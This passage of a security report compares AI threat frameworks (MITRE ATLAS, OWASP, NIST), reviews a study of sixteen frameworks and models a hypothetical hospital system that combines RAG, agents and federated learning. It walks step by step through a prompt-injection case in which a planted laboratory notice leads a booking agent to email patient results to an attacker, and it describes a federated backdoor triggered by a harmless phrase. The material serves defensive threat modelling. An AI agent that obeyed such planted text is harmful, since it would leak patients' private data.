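The most detailed catalogue of attackers' methods is ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE. Version 5.0.0, of September 2025, lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting initial access, and a technique is a way to achieve it. This version added the poisoning of an agent's memory, and a rating of the evidence for each technique as feasible in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or realised in an actual attack.

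ATLAS has since grown quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one project with industry helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes a new version every month.

In version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026), MITRE labels techniques as predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or enterprise. Agents therefore have their own label, but RAG doesn't. Collecting passwords from a RAG database, for instance, is labelled both generative and agentic. MITRE rates that technique as demonstrated and stealing data through an agent's tools as realised.

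The labels are only a rough guide. For example, an entry about stolen browser cookies is labeled only as predictive AI, even though it covers chat histories and agents' control panels.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes separate top-ten lists for language models and for agents. The list for language models has an entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which mainly concerns RAG, and one on "excessive agency". The list for agents includes misuse of tools, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. In April 2025, OWASP also published a guide to threats in multi-agent systems, which Hub France IA cites.

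| Framework and version | RAG | Agents | Federated learning | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy, March 2025 | Under generative AI | Under generative AI, with a short section | Mainly under model poisoning | A way to protect training data |
| ATLAS, version 2026.07 | Generative and agentic labels | Own label | No label of its own | No label of its own |
| OWASP list for language models, 2025 edition | Own entry | One entry | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
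| OWASP list for agents, December 2025 | Part of memory and context poisoning | Whole list | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
| NIST control overlays, drafts of 2025 and 2026 | No use case of its own | Two use cases | No use case of its own | No use case of its own |

None of these frameworks groups the four techniques together. Four of the five treat agents separately, which fits the conclusion that the argument works best for them.

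The overlays are the least finished. An outline from NIST (2026), dated January, lists a planned overview, followed by reports on predictive AI, generative AI and developers, then at least one more. An executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST renamed the project in October 2026 but left its use cases unchanged.

### A study of sixteen frameworks

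In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty tried to measure how well sixteen frameworks cover systems with several agents. They wrote it for Crew Scaler, a small organisation applying for charitable status, in response to a request for information from NIST.

The researchers first compiled a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters. They then used a generative model to find threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI reviewed these first, and the researchers revised or removed threats that were redundant, wrong or off the subject. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning and trust between agents. The researchers scored each framework against every item on a three-point scale, for a total of 3,088 scores.

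OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3 percent. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office did best on the development and operation of systems. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (an agent may handle the same request differently each time), with an average of 1.231, and next lowest on data leakage, with 1.340. Five of the items had no coverage in any framework.

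The abstract also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems to contradict the figure of 65.3 percent. A framework that covered 65.3 percent of all items would have to cover at least that share of some category. Most likely, the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. An average of 1.96 would then give 65.3 percent, but a framework that covered nothing would still get 33 percent. A score of 1.96 is only 48 percent of the way from no coverage to full coverage, and just below the researchers' minimum average of 2.

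The list of threats also makes low scores more likely. The researchers' prompts required the model to explain how each threat differs from those already documented for single models, including in NIST's publications, and a list that leaves out what older frameworks cover will make them look incomplete.

Some items are also weak evidence that multi-agent systems need separate treatment. One involves a malicious browser extension that captures keystrokes so that a user accidentally approves an action, which could happen with a single agent. Two others cover the same problem, tools that run unseen behind an on-screen suggestion, so it is counted twice.

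Other items are more useful. In one, an approval request goes out on a Friday, and the system automatically approves it after two hours without a response, before anyone returns on Monday. An operator could check for this in an afternoon.

The researchers published before they had finished surveying the evidence for each threat. For now, their ranking is a reasonable basis for starting with OWASP's material on agents, but the percentages don't measure how much risk a framework removes. The study also doesn't test whether the four techniques form a category of their own, because it treats RAG as a component of an agent system.

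### A hospital system with all four techniques

Suppose ten hospitals train a language model through federated learning. Each hospital then uses the model to answer staff questions from its own records and lets an agent book appointments through email and a calendar. The model runs on protected hardware that the hospitals rent from a cloud provider.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | When an attack takes effect | Property at risk | First control |
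|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's model update | A dishonest member, or an intruder there | After the training round; a backdoor waits for its trigger | Integrity | Limit the size of updates |
| Updates arriving at the training server | The server's operator | During training | Confidentiality | Secure aggregation |
| Letters and forms in the records | Anyone whose letter the hospital files | When a search returns the text | Integrity | Record who wrote each text |
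| Questions about the records | Staff, or a thief with a staff password | At once | Confidentiality | Check access rights before the search |
| Vector database | Its host, or a thief | Once someone copies it | Confidentiality | Encrypt it and restrict access |
| Emails to the booking agent | Anyone | When the agent reads them | Integrity and availability | Limit what the agent may change |
| Description of the calendar tool | The tool's maker | In every session until the hospital disconnects it | Integrity and confidentiality | Require new approval after any change |
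| The agent's memory | Anyone whose text the agent takes notes on | In later sessions | Integrity | Keep separate notes for each patient |
| Memory of the rented server | The cloud provider's technicians | While the model runs | Confidentiality | Accept only machines at approved sites |
| Encrypted answers on the network | Anyone who can watch the traffic | During each answer | Confidentiality | Send each answer in one piece |

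The hospital should probably start with the letters and emails, because any stranger can send one at almost no cost. An email that led the agent to fill the calendar with false bookings would keep real patients from getting appointments. An interposer on the rented server could expose far more data, but an attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre.

Counting new entry points isn't enough, as the questions about the records show. Staff could already type questions into an ordinary model, so RAG doesn't add this entry point. But RAG makes it much more dangerous, because the same chat window now gives access to every patient file that the search can return.

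### A letter that sends out test results

Some attacks pass through two of these techniques. In this example, planted text enters through RAG and does its damage through the agent:

1. An attacker uses the hospital's public contact form to send a notice that seems to come from a laboratory. It says that every invitation for a blood test must include the patient's latest results and go to an extra address as well.
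2. The hospital's software files the notice with other letters from laboratories, which all staff may search. For weeks, nobody asks about blood tests.
3. A nurse asks the booking agent to arrange a blood test. The agent asks the records assistant what the laboratory requires, and the assistant finds the notice and repeats the rule.
4. The agent looks up the patient's results with the nurse's access rights, puts them in the calendar invitation and adds the extra address.
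5. The calendar server sends the invitation, and the attacker receives the results.

Every access check succeeds. The nurse may read the results, the agent may send invitations, and the rented hardware is running the approved software.

A team that examined only the records assistant would note that it can't send anything, so the worst outcome they would expect is a wrong answer about a laboratory's rules, which a nurse might notice. A team that examined only the agent would worry about emails from strangers but might well trust the hospital's own records assistant. Both teams could miss the leak, even if each described its own system accurately.

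ATLAS handles this better than a list of techniques does because it follows an attacker's steps. One of MITRE's entries describes malicious text that enters through a public-facing application and stays inactive until a RAG system indexes it or an agent acts on it. Another describes an agent's tool sending out data through an action that looks normal. Together, the two entries cover most of this attack.

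As with the travel assistant and the hotel deposit, the records assistant has to pass on the source of the rule so that the calendar software can block a recipient whose address came from an outside letter.

Federated learning could make a similar attack harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the later input. A dishonest hospital in the group can influence the training and deliver the trigger in an ordinary letter to another hospital. A filter that searched the letter for hidden commands would find nothing, because the trigger could be a harmless phrase. This case is hypothetical, and few hospitals would have a motive.
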